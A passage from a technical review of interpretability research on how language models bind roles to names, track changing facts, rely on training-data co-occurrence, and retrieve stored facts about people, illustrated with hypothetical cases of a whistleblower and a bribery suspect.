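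The experiment behind the 20% figure forces the routes to disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same item, so the figure is not an accuracy rate. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional route agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the item they pointed to. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, the lexical route had less effect, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair. If the same holds for news reports, a model that makes a mistake on a long list of defendants should tend to give one of them the sentence of someone listed nearby. None of the studies cited here tested this on real articles, but it would be easy to check.

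The number of people a model can keep track of at once varies widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models a list that assigned a task to each name, then asked for one person's task. They recorded the number of name-task pairs at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its one-pair level to chance. The number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could register, with a median of 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. Size didn't always help, since models in the Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Leading chatbots are much larger, so these counts are weak evidence about their limits.

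### When the facts change

People's roles can change over the course of an article, as when a suspect is cleared or a witness becomes a defendant. A careful reader might keep track of each person's current role. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked whether models do this as they read or work out the answer only when asked.

The researchers used puzzles that describe the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and finally ask what one box contains. They trained two kinds of probe on CodeLlama 13B, at the last token before the answer. One kind predicted which box each object was in, which should be possible if the model keeps a running list. For objects mentioned in the text, it was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The other kind predicted only whether an object was in the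 box the question asked about, and it was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model seems to put together the information about one box when the question comes, without keeping all seven up to date.

A list could still be spread over many tokens or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. But Tang and colleagues also looked for an updated record of the affected box in the phrases that describe each change, and found none.

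How the model removed objects supports their account more strongly. It put a "removed" tag on the object, which made that object less likely in any later answer. Erasing the tag at the object brought the object back into the model's answers. Probes could also read the tag at the box number, but erasing it there had no effect. The model therefore acted as though the object had gone from every box. This doesn't matter in the standard puzzles, where no object is in two boxes, so Tang and colleagues wrote new puzzles where it does matter.

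| Puzzle | CodeLlama 13B loses the object | Llama 3.1 70B loses the object |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box and later puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

In the puzzles with the hat and the pills, erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures.

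The same fault could affect statements about people. Suppose an article says that Quill and Hask both faced a bribery charge and that prosecutors dropped the charge against Quill. A model that records that a charge was dropped, but not whose, might conclude that Hask's was dropped too. The study didn't test statements about people, and its models are well behind today's best. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps models with such puzzles because each step covers a shorter stretch of text. A chatbot that reasons in writing before it answers may therefore avoid many of these errors.

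### Why reading a role doesn't store it

A good current model should get the roles right when it reads a short, plain account. Mistakes are more likely with compressed sentences, long lists of names and facts that change partway through. So if a chatbot retrieves a simple, accurate article and still reverses the roles, it can probably read the sentence correctly but may have drawn on something else, such as another page or its own weights.

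A model doesn't automatically store in its weights what it reads correctly. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, pairings learned from the prompt have to be in the model's activations, which are gone once it has finished with the text. During training, only the changes to the weights remain. The tags would be of no use in the weights anyway, since "second pair" means nothing outside the text it came from. Quill might be in the first pair in one article and the fifth in the next. To store the fact that Quill reported Hask, the weights have to connect the role to her name.

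A model that is good at reading roles from text may even face less pressure in training to store them in its weights. Once an article has said that Quill reported Hask, such a model can predict later references to her role from the article itself. Stored knowledge then helps mainly in the opening lines, before the article has stated the roles. This is an inference from how training works, and none of these studies measured it.

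It does fit the result from Lampinen and colleagues, whose model could match invented celebrities to descriptions in its prompt but not to descriptions it had only been fine-tuned on. A model could likewise read every report of the Hask case correctly and later, when the reports are no longer in its prompt, name whichever person it associates more strongly with bribery.

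## How far training-data co-occurrence decides factual answers

If a model names whichever person it associates more strongly with bribery, we should be able to predict its answers by counting how often each person's name appears with the word "bribery" in its training text. Researchers have compared such counts with models' answers for tens of thousands of facts, and the two often agree, but showing that the counts cause the answers is much harder.

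### The fill-in-the-blank test

Much of this work uses LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to find out whether a language model could replace a database. They took triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), turned each into a sentence with the object missing, and counted the model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word above about 21,000 others. On the largest set of facts, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations. A conventional system that extracts triples from text scored 33.8%, even though the researchers gave it sentences stating the facts.

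That was impressive for a model that nobody had trained to answer such questions, but a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%. Results for people were much worse than the average. On a separate set of facts, BERT-large got 16.1% of birthplaces and 14.0% of places of death right, compared with 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as capitals. Petroni and colleagues warned that even the right answers might come from co-occurrence patterns.

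LAMA could not have tested roles, because every answer had to be a single token, which excludes most full names, and the blank always stood for the object. It could include a question about where Dante was born, but not one about who reported Tom Hask.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Critics soon found several ways a model could fill in a blank without having learned the fact. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native languages of French actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Kurdish" for Kad Merad, apparently basing its answers on how the names looked.

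To find out how much such guesses contributed to the scores, Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. One filter deleted those with the answer inside the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For another, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, then asked the same about "Marais". If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name, they removed the question about the actor. BERT's average score fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drop is only a rough measure of guessing, because a model may have learned that Marais was French and also be able to guess it, and the filters may have missed subtler clues. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel gave such guesses as one reason for building a new test, which also allows answers of more than one token.

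A surname may help a model guess someone's nationality but hardly helps it identify who paid a bribe, so the other two shortcuts matter more for roles. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that BERT-large correctly completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with "Moscow", but gave the same answer when "was born" was changed to "was not born".

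This example is a little worse than the average for birthplaces, where the top answer stayed the same 20.1% of the time. For relations that link many subjects to many objects, the figure was 54.2%. Even when the top answer changed, the model's ranking of possible answers changed little. Some of the new answers were countries instead of cities. Kassner and Schütze concluded that models mostly fill the blank with a word that co-occurs with the subject and ignore the negation.

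Putting a misleading word before the question also changed BERT's answers. Given "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of", BERT answered "Kiev". This was tested on 386 birthplace questions that BERT had answered correctly, each time using a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked fairly high. Only 0.5% of its answers were still right. Adding twenty neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question hardly improved accuracy. A random word reduced accuracy by only 11.7 points, so the unusual format alone does not explain the errors.

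Models are harder to mislead about subjects that appear often in their training data. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models a false statement and then had them complete the same sentence. When the statement was that Harare is the capital of Florida, the answer was still "Zimbabwe", but when it was that the capital of the Kingdom of Hungary is Connecticut, the answer was "Connecticut". The study compared these choices with how often each subject appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The results suggest that a model more often keeps to its stored answer when it has more knowledge of the subject. If that holds for people, the wording of a question should most affect answers about someone obscure, such as Mara Quill.

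### Comparing answers with counts

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of co-occurrence directly in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. For each LAMA fact, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and each possible answer. The models did better when the right answer appeared in a larger share of the documents that mention the subject. This held at every model size and after fine-tuning on LAMA facts, even for the facts in the fine-tuning data.

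Kang and Choi also tested a method with no neural network. For each question, it considered only words that correctly answer some question about the same relation, and chose the one that shared the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J did when limited to the same words. Equal scores don't prove that GPT-J relies on co-occurrence, since the two may have succeeded on different questions. But a score of 60% on this test isn't enough to show relational knowledge, because counting shared documents does as well.

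In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer shared more training documents with the subject than the correct answer did. This figure was 95% for facts whose correct answer appeared least often with the subject. GPT-J gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in only 19. It also gave Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14) as the place where Yutaka Abe died.

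The 95% figure is weaker evidence of co-occurrence bias than it looks, because when the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, a wrong answer can easily have a higher count, even if the model makes mistakes at random. When the correct answer appears in every document about the subject, the figure has to be 0%. The overall 38% is more useful. In the other 62% of failures, simple co-occurrence counts did not favor GPT-J's answer. The wrong answers themselves are better evidence of bias. Where the correct answer was rare, GPT-J's answer still appeared, on average, in about a quarter or more of the subject's documents, so the model was not picking words at random.

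These are also counts of names, not people. Tim Mitchell is a common name, so the 246 documents may be about several men. A model that answers "London" could have merged two of them, and better counting would not have prevented that.

Two of the best-known illustrations of this bias began as hypothetical examples. In slides about their study, Kang and Choi imagined a model that names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife. In the paper, they imagined one that takes Toronto for the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa". *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree* (2025) later reported that two GPT-Neo models do answer "Toronto", and attributed this to co-occurrence. That may be the cause, but Toronto is also the capital of Ontario, so the models could have learned that fact and misapplied it to Canada.

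### Why a correlation is not enough

Journalists put Mara Quill's name beside Tom Hask's because she reported him. Each such article adds one to the co-occurrence count for the two names and gives a model another chance to learn who reported whom. A model that stored only relational facts and never relied on counts would therefore still do best on facts about people whose names appear together most often.

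The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to change the counts in the training text, train the model again, and see whether its answers change. That is very expensive for a large model. Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate the result without retraining. They drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. The part about subjects and objects is roughly this:

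true fact → how often subject and object co-occur → training text → model → answer

true fact → training text

The effect of co-occurrence counts is hard to isolate because the truth of a fact affects the training text both through those counts and directly, through sentences that state the fact. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by writing "anti-patterns" for 35 relations, which are prompts that the original fact doesn't answer. Each calls for the same kind of object, but probably a different one. For example, Safari is a product of Apple, but a model that also completes "Safari was sold to" with "Apple" is probably ignoring the relation.

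They then compared the object that co-occurs most with a subject against the runner-up. The most frequent object usually has a much higher count, and a high count can affect the answer in its own right. They therefore compared objects within bands of similar counts and averaged the results:

P(answer | do(top)) = Σ P(answer | top, band) × P(band)

Here "top" means that an object is the one most often found with the subject, and "answer" means that the model gives that object. The "do" marks an estimate of what would happen if someone made the object top, rather than what happens when it already is. The effect is the difference between the probability of "answer" when an object is made top and the probability for objects that are not top.

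A hypothetical example shows why the bands matter. Suppose that in the high-count band, a model gives top objects 60% of the time and runners-up 40%, and that in the low-count band it gives them 20% and 10% of the time. If 40% of top objects but only 10% of runners-up have high counts, the model gives top objects 36% of the time overall and runners-up 13%, a gap of 23 points. Within the bands, the gaps are only 20 and 10 points. A quarter of all objects have high counts, so weighting the gaps by band size gives an adjusted effect of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points.

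For BERT-base the real effect was 18.5 points, and 25 other training runs of the same design averaged 17.8. A simulated model that always gives the correct answer scored 0.2, so knowing the facts does not by itself produce a large effect. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored only 5.8. It relied more on a different shortcut, choosing the object that most often follows a phrase, regardless of the subject.

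These averages hide enormous differences between relations:

| Relation | Effect of being the most frequent object, in points |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.01 |
| Place of birth | 1.9 |
| Field of work | 2.0 |
| Continent | 50.8 |
| Capital of | 57.6 |
| Manufacturer | 57.7 |

The three weakest effects are all for facts about people. One is place of birth, the relation Elazar and colleagues used to introduce the problem, in their example about Obama and Chicago. So their study is good evidence that co-occurrence influences BERT's answers about capitals and manufacturers, but almost no evidence that it decides BERT's answers about a person's birthplace or job.

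This doesn't mean that BERT stored those facts properly. The study suggests several reasons for a weak effect, including that the model never retained the facts. BERT's score of about 16% on birthplaces in LAMA makes that plausible. It may have guessed from names or defaulted to a large city, and neither would produce a preference for the place most often mentioned with that person.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes the graph includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can check from the data alone. Retraining would avoid this problem, as would writing the training text from scratch, which is practical with a small set of invented facts. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze took the second approach in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) to study what a model learns from the facts in its training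 data. Their models applied some rules of inference correctly but struggled to combine two facts.

### Newer models

Companies don't publish the training text of their leading chatbots, so outsiders can't repeat the frequency study on them. Kang and Choi tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using co-occurrence counts from the Pile instead. Both models did worse on facts whose parts rarely co-occur, although the larger models were more accurate overall. The Pile is an imperfect substitute, but it probably reflects which facts are common on the internet.

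More recent tests mostly look for symptoms of such a bias. The 2026 study of 22 models found that they tended to pick well-known wrong answers, and Yoon and colleagues found that current models repeated their usual answer when a question was negated. Both results are consistent with an influence of frequency, but neither study measured co-occurrence in the models' training data.

A single familiar name can also affect how a model reasons. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) tested models on variants of a psychology puzzle about a woman called Linda and concluded that they have a strong bias toward the name. Across 500 comparisons, Llama 3 70B gave different results for the two versions 271 times, and 253 of those differences went the same way. GPT-4o's differences split 14 to 18, no more than chance, but they split 64 to 22 when it reasoned step by step, so written reasoning does not always prevent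 this sort of influence. However, these were logic puzzles, and the name had nothing to do with any stored fact.

The newest direct measurements come from small models whose training text is fully known. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, the study of children's speech, transformers relied on co-occurrence early in training but apparently less later. The same happened when photographs replaced the written scenes.

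The study measured the share of variation between 100 nouns that co-occurrence explained. That share may have fallen because the transformers stopped relying on co-occurrence, as the study suggests. Or it may have fallen because they stopped improving on the high-count nouns first and then caught up on the others. In that case, co-occurrence affected how soon a model learned each word but not how well it predicted the word in the end. An intervention gives some support to the first explanation. Switching off the attention heads that carry information from the scene to the word raised the average loss on the word from about 4.8 to 5.6, while switching off random heads made no difference. So the model was using information from the scene, not just producing words that are common in general.

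### Invented countries and cities

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, such as Copperton in Andoria, is the most direct attempt to separate co-occurrence from factual knowledge. Each capital is known for one animal, which for Copperton is the lion. These facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, so neither fame nor earlier exposure can explain the results.

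The plain statements are called Narrative text and the indirect ones Referencing text. In one Referencing passage, Copperton might be colored green and three random cities red, blue and yellow, followed by the statement that the capital of Andoria is green. Two other templates are multiple-choice questions answered with only a letter.

After fine-tuning models on one style or the other, they calculated two ratios:

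comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. One that merely produces "Copperton" whenever "capital" and "Andoria" appear should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1. For instance, if it gave Copperton a probability of 0.9 in the affirmative sentence and 0.85 in the negated one, and gave another city 0.001, its comparison ratio would be 900 and its negation ratio about 1.06. Models trained on Narrative text showed this pattern, while those trained on Referencing text had both ratios well above 1.

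The question-answering scores point the same way.

| Question | LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 53.1% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
| Which city's famous animal is faster, and similar | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
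| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

The problem persisted in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% on the two-fact questions after training on Narrative text and 91.2% after training on Referencing text. The advantage of Referencing text was much smaller on real facts that had recently entered Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4% of questions that combine these facts before training, 61.3% after training on ordinary statements, and 74.6% after training on Referencing text.

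### Where the new knowledge sits

Zhang and colleagues undid the training a few layers at a time. Direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers in models trained on Narrative text, and on the lowest third in models trained on Referencing text. The researchers concluded that a transformer stores co-occurrence mostly in its middle layers and factual associations in its lower ones.

This suggested a remedy, which they call active forgetting:

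1. Fine-tune the model on ordinary Narrative text until the loss stops falling.
2. Reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original weights, and keep the changes to the lower third.
3. Fine-tune the whole model again on the same text.

The idea is that once the co-occurrence pattern predicts the text perfectly, training no longer pushes the model to learn the fact. Erasing the pattern raises the loss again, so the lower layers can keep learning. For LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% on the two-fact questions and from 61.3% to 66.2% on the recent Wikipedia facts. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the researchers tried several training lengths for each method and kept the best.

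The remedy helps, but it recovers less than a quarter of the gap between the two styles of text on the invented facts. In a further comparison, where only the lowest third of the layers could change, the model still answered every direct question but scored only 40.5% on the two-fact ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that the lower layers will store co-occurrence if they are the only ones available. A change in the lower layers therefore does not reliably show that a model has learned a fact properly.

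### Whether the models learned a relation

The experiment clearly shows that the way a fact is written can greatly affect how useful a model's knowledge of it is. It is less clear that one style taught the model co-occurrence and the other taught it the fact.

The multiple-choice score deserves little weight. Two of the three Referencing templates are multiple-choice questions, and according to the appendix, a model trained on either one will score close to 100% on the multiple-choice test, which makes the result meaningless. The 92.5% on two-fact questions doesn't have this problem because those questions are in a different format.

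A more serious difficulty is that Referencing text doesn't really remove co-occurrence. Each passage about Andoria mentions four cities. Copperton is always one of them, while the other three change at random from passage to passage. If those three are drawn from the 19 other capitals in the dataset, each of the 19 should appear in about 16% of the passages about Andoria, against 100% for Copperton. Counting the cities across all the passages would easily identify the capital.

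The Referencing text gives the model no fixed phrase to complete. To predict "green" or the letter "C", the model has to link Andoria with Copperton and express that link through a label that changes every time. Training on this text rewards a link that the model can use in many ways, while training on the Narrative text also rewards one that works only inside a familiar sentence. This difference explains the scores about as well as the contrast between co-occurrence and fact does.

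Zhang and colleagues include the relation word in their use of "co-occurrence", which adds to the confusion. A model that has learned to produce "Copperton" after "capital" and "Andoria" has learned more than an association between a name and a topic. It may even have memorized the whole sentence, including the word order.

The better models didn't need to learn a relation either. Each country in the dataset has one city, and each city has one animal. A model with two plain links, Andoria–Copperton and Copperton–lion, could answer the two-fact question by following them, without representing that one means "capital of" and the other "famous for". The links could also be symmetric, because countries and animals are easy to tell apart. This fails with people, because links from Quill to Hask and from both to bribery don't determine who paid the bribe and who reported it.

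The negation ratio should partly show how far co-occurrence decides a model's answers, but it also depends on how well the model handles the word "not". Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. It memorized about 90% of the statements it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it classified every new one correctly. So a model that could learn to handle negation can still complete negated sentences badly if it hasn't had the right kind of training.

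Both versions of LLaMA started from the same pre-trained model, with the same grasp of "not", yet only the one trained on Narrative text had a negation ratio near 1. The Narrative training must have made the difference, but it could have done so just by strengthening a phrase. Narrative text repeats the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", which never appears in Referencing text. Yoon and colleagues argue that models push a negated answer down too weakly when it has strong support. If so, the model trained more thoroughly on the answer would have the ratio closer to 1, whatever else it knew. Calculating the ratio for "The capital city of France is not" would be a useful check. If that ratio is also near 1, a ratio near 1 for Andoria is no evidence that the model lacks the fact.

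A version of the experiment with people could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could invent a few dozen people and put each pair into two scandals, with one person reporting the other in the first and the roles reversed in the second. Every name would appear equally often with every other word, including "reported" and "guilty", and only the role in a particular scandal would differ. They could write the cases in both styles and ask who reported whom in each. A model that had learned only links between names and topics would do no better than chance, however flexibly it could use those links. If Referencing text still produced scores above 90%, that would be good evidence that models learn relations from it. If the scores fell to about 50%, its success with Andoria probably came from a more usable association.

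## How a model retrieves a stored fact about a person

Two models can score equally well on questions about Quill and Hask but answer them in different ways. One might look up what Quill did, while the other combines two kinds of information: what is associated with her name and what type of answer the question requires. Researchers try to distinguish these methods with causal interventions, mostly on facts about athletes, musicians and countries that the model already gets right.

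### From the name to the answer

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has to produce "basketball" after "of", several tokens after the name. At "Jordan", it hasn't yet reached the words "plays the sport of", so whatever it does there has to serve any question that might follow.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each. For the Jordan prompt, their account would run as follows:

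1. In the early layers, MLP blocks enrich the residual stream at the last token of the name with information about Jordan.
2. Attention heads carry information from "plays the sport" to the last position, "of".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read from the enriched name and extract "basketball".

To find the order of these steps, they stopped the last position from attending to certain words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and had its main effect in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last position before the information about the person does.

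To see what enrichment adds, the researchers converted the activation at the name's last token into a ranking of vocabulary words. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words counted as attributes. Switching off early MLP blocks in GPT-2 lowered that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

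An "attribute" in this test is any fairly uncommon word from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, so the test measures association. "Bribery" would count as an attribute of Mara Quill whether she had paid the bribes or reported them. GPT-2's words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The activation may contain more structure, but a list of words can't show it.

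Enrichment can also retrieve information about the wrong person or thing. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, built an "entity lens", which estimates what a model is ready to produce about a name after the neutral words "is known for". For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in OLMo-3-7B was "whistlebl". He has nothing to do with whistleblowing, but a law firm called Thommessen is known for it. The first name apparently wasn't enough for the model to identify him.

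In the extraction stage, the model selects one item from everything it has associated with the name. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, Geva and colleagues found at least one layer where the attention output alone ranked the final answer first. That share fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the name. In the enriched representation of the name, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads did more than pass on the top-ranked word.

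Where a model stores facts may depend on its architecture. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP blocks play a key part in GPT-style models, but Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

### Adding up partial answers

This account leaves open how the heads settle on "basketball" and not "Chicago", where Jordan spent most of his career. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at individual heads in Pythia-2.8b, another small open model. They measured how much each head adds to a word's logit, the score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. A final logit is roughly the sum of what all the heads and MLP blocks contribute. They also divided each head's contribution according to the words it came from:

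ratio = average amount read from the name / average amount read from the relation words

The "amount" is how much the head adds to the logit of the correct answer. For a given relation, a head is a subject head if the ratio is above 10, a relation head if it is below 1/10, and a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads extract facts about the person largely regardless of the question. One of them extracts "basketball" but no other sport. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still substantially raises the score of "basketball".

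After "plays the sport of", relation heads raise the scores of many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. Replacing the output of the top few relation heads with their output for another subject did not reduce performance on average, so these heads contribute little or nothing specific to the person. The MLP blocks at the last position also raise the scores of many sports without favoring the right one. Mixed heads extract the right answer from the name and a range of possible answers from the relation words.

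The following invented logits show how such contributions can combine.

| Word | From the name | From "sport" | Total for sport | From "country" | Total for country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| America | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| tennis | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The name column doesn't depend on the relation, so on its own it would give "basketball" for both questions. The "sport" column gives basketball and tennis the same score, because it doesn't depend on the person. Together they give the right answer to both questions. The irrelevant contributions do little harm, because a lead of 5 makes "basketball" about 150 times as likely as "tennis" (e^5 ≈ 148).

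The sum gives a wrong answer if one part is too strong. If Jordan's name added 8 to "basketball" instead of 5, the model would answer "basketball" when asked which country he comes from, because "basketball" would score 8 and "America" 7. The answer can also be wrong if the name adds too little, which happens with obscure people. Suppose a little-known tennis player's name adds only 1 to "tennis", and the relation words add 5 to "basketball" and 3 to "tennis". The model will then answer "basketball", by 5 to 4, because it is the more common answer.

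An error of that kind could lead a model to describe a whistleblower as a criminal. If a prompt about Mara Quill and the bribery case ends with "was found", the other words may strongly favor "guilty" as the next word, and her name may have too little effect to prevent it. ChatGPT's claim about Brian Hood would fit this explanation, though nobody has traced how the model produced it.

Chughtai and colleagues have good evidence that these separate contributions exist, but their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

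### Two cases with the roles reversed

Simple addition works for Jordan because only one of the things associated with him is a sport. It can also work for a single scandal: if "reported" is more strongly associated with Quill and "guilty" with Hask, a model can identify who reported and who was guilty using only a label on each name.

Suppose, however, that Quill reported Hask for bribery, and that years later Hask reported Quill for leaking data. For each part of a question, take the amount it adds to Quill's score and subtract the amount it adds to Hask's. A positive total makes the model answer "Quill", and a negative one "Hask". To get everything right, it needs:

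bribery + reporter > 0

bribery + culprit < 0

leak + reporter < 0

leak + culprit > 0

Adding the top and bottom lines gives a positive total for the four quantities, but adding the middle two gives a negative total for the same quantities. The total can't be both positive and negative, so a model that only adds can answer at most three of the questions correctly, however much it has read about the two cases.

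Multiplication solves the problem. Let bribery be 1 and the leak −1, and let "reporter" be 1 and "culprit" −1. Multiplying the case by the role gives the right sign for all four questions. In a transformer, this would mean the relation changes what the model reads from the case or the name, instead of only adding its own contribution to the answer scores afterwards.

Real models do some of this. Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the name. They also found that information about the subject spreads to the relation words, so mixed heads often favor the right answer even when they read from those words. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives more direct evidence, using questions about facts that change over time. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject.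 Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject could also change the model's answer, which shows that these heads contributed to it.

A model with a different design can use the relation earlier. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. In its first layer, attention can already carry information from the words for the relation to the name. Keeping only that link preserved 84% of the effect of the layer's attention. A left-to-right model can do something similar only if the question puts the relation before the name.

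### One map for each relation

If a model stores relations as such, one rule might answer the same question about many people. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for rules of a particularly simple form:

object ≈ W_r · s + b_r

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r depend on the relation r but not on the subject. The researchers estimated both from eight examples by calculating how the model's output responds to small changes in s. They also scaled up W_r because its estimates were too small.

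They tested each map in two ways. "Faithfulness" is how often the map predicts the model's own answer for a new subject. "Causality" is how often running the map backwards lets them change the model's answer as intended. For example, they altered the activation at "Miles Davis" to change GPT-J's answer for his instrument from the trumpet to the guitar. The table gives the range across several wordings of each question.

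| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete's sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

For 48% of the 47 relations, the map matched GPT-J's answers for a majority of subjects. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations the map matched worst were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Rohweder and colleagues found the same contrast in OLMo-3-7B, where the maps matched the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

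So the method works least well for facts that connect two people, which are the ones most like "Quill reported Hask". This doesn't mean the model lacks those facts, since it named the CEOs correctly. It may retrieve them in a more complicated way, or the method may miss a simple map that exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the approximation behind these maps "crude". Using a different method, they found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

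### Linear maps and training frequency

A relation tends to have a better map when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched the training text of the OLMo models and GPT-J for the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations. In OLMo, average co-occurrence correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subject or object alone.

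For OLMo-7B, causality was usually above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Reaching it earlier or later in training made little difference. These are averages for whole relations, so a model doesn't necessarily need 1,000 articles about Quill and Hask to learn what she did.

A model can recall a fact without a linear map. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. But the causality score for that relation was 44%. Rare facts may therefore be available to a model in a form that linear maps don't capture.

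As in the earlier studies of factual answers, a correlation with frequency doesn't show that the model relies on co-occurrence. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation with co-occurrence (0.46) in OLMo-3-7B, but they measured faithfulness rather than causality, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Their main result raises more doubt about what the maps show. The entity lens is given only the name and the words "is known for". Across 28 relations, how highly it ranked the model's answers correlated at 0.74 with how faithful the maps were. A relation seems to have a good map largely when its answer is prominent among the things the model associates with the name. That would also explain the poor results for parents. When OLMo-3-7B wrote freely about people, it mentioned their fathers only 11% of the time.

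In the formula, b_r depends only on the relation, while W_r · s should hold the information about the subject that the relation needs. If so, replacing W_r · s with the corresponding term from another relation should make the answer wrong. Rohweder and colleagues then tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and on 24 athletes.

| Question | Correct with its own subject term | With the other relation's term | With the entity lens |
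|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Country's largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Athlete's position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 21 |

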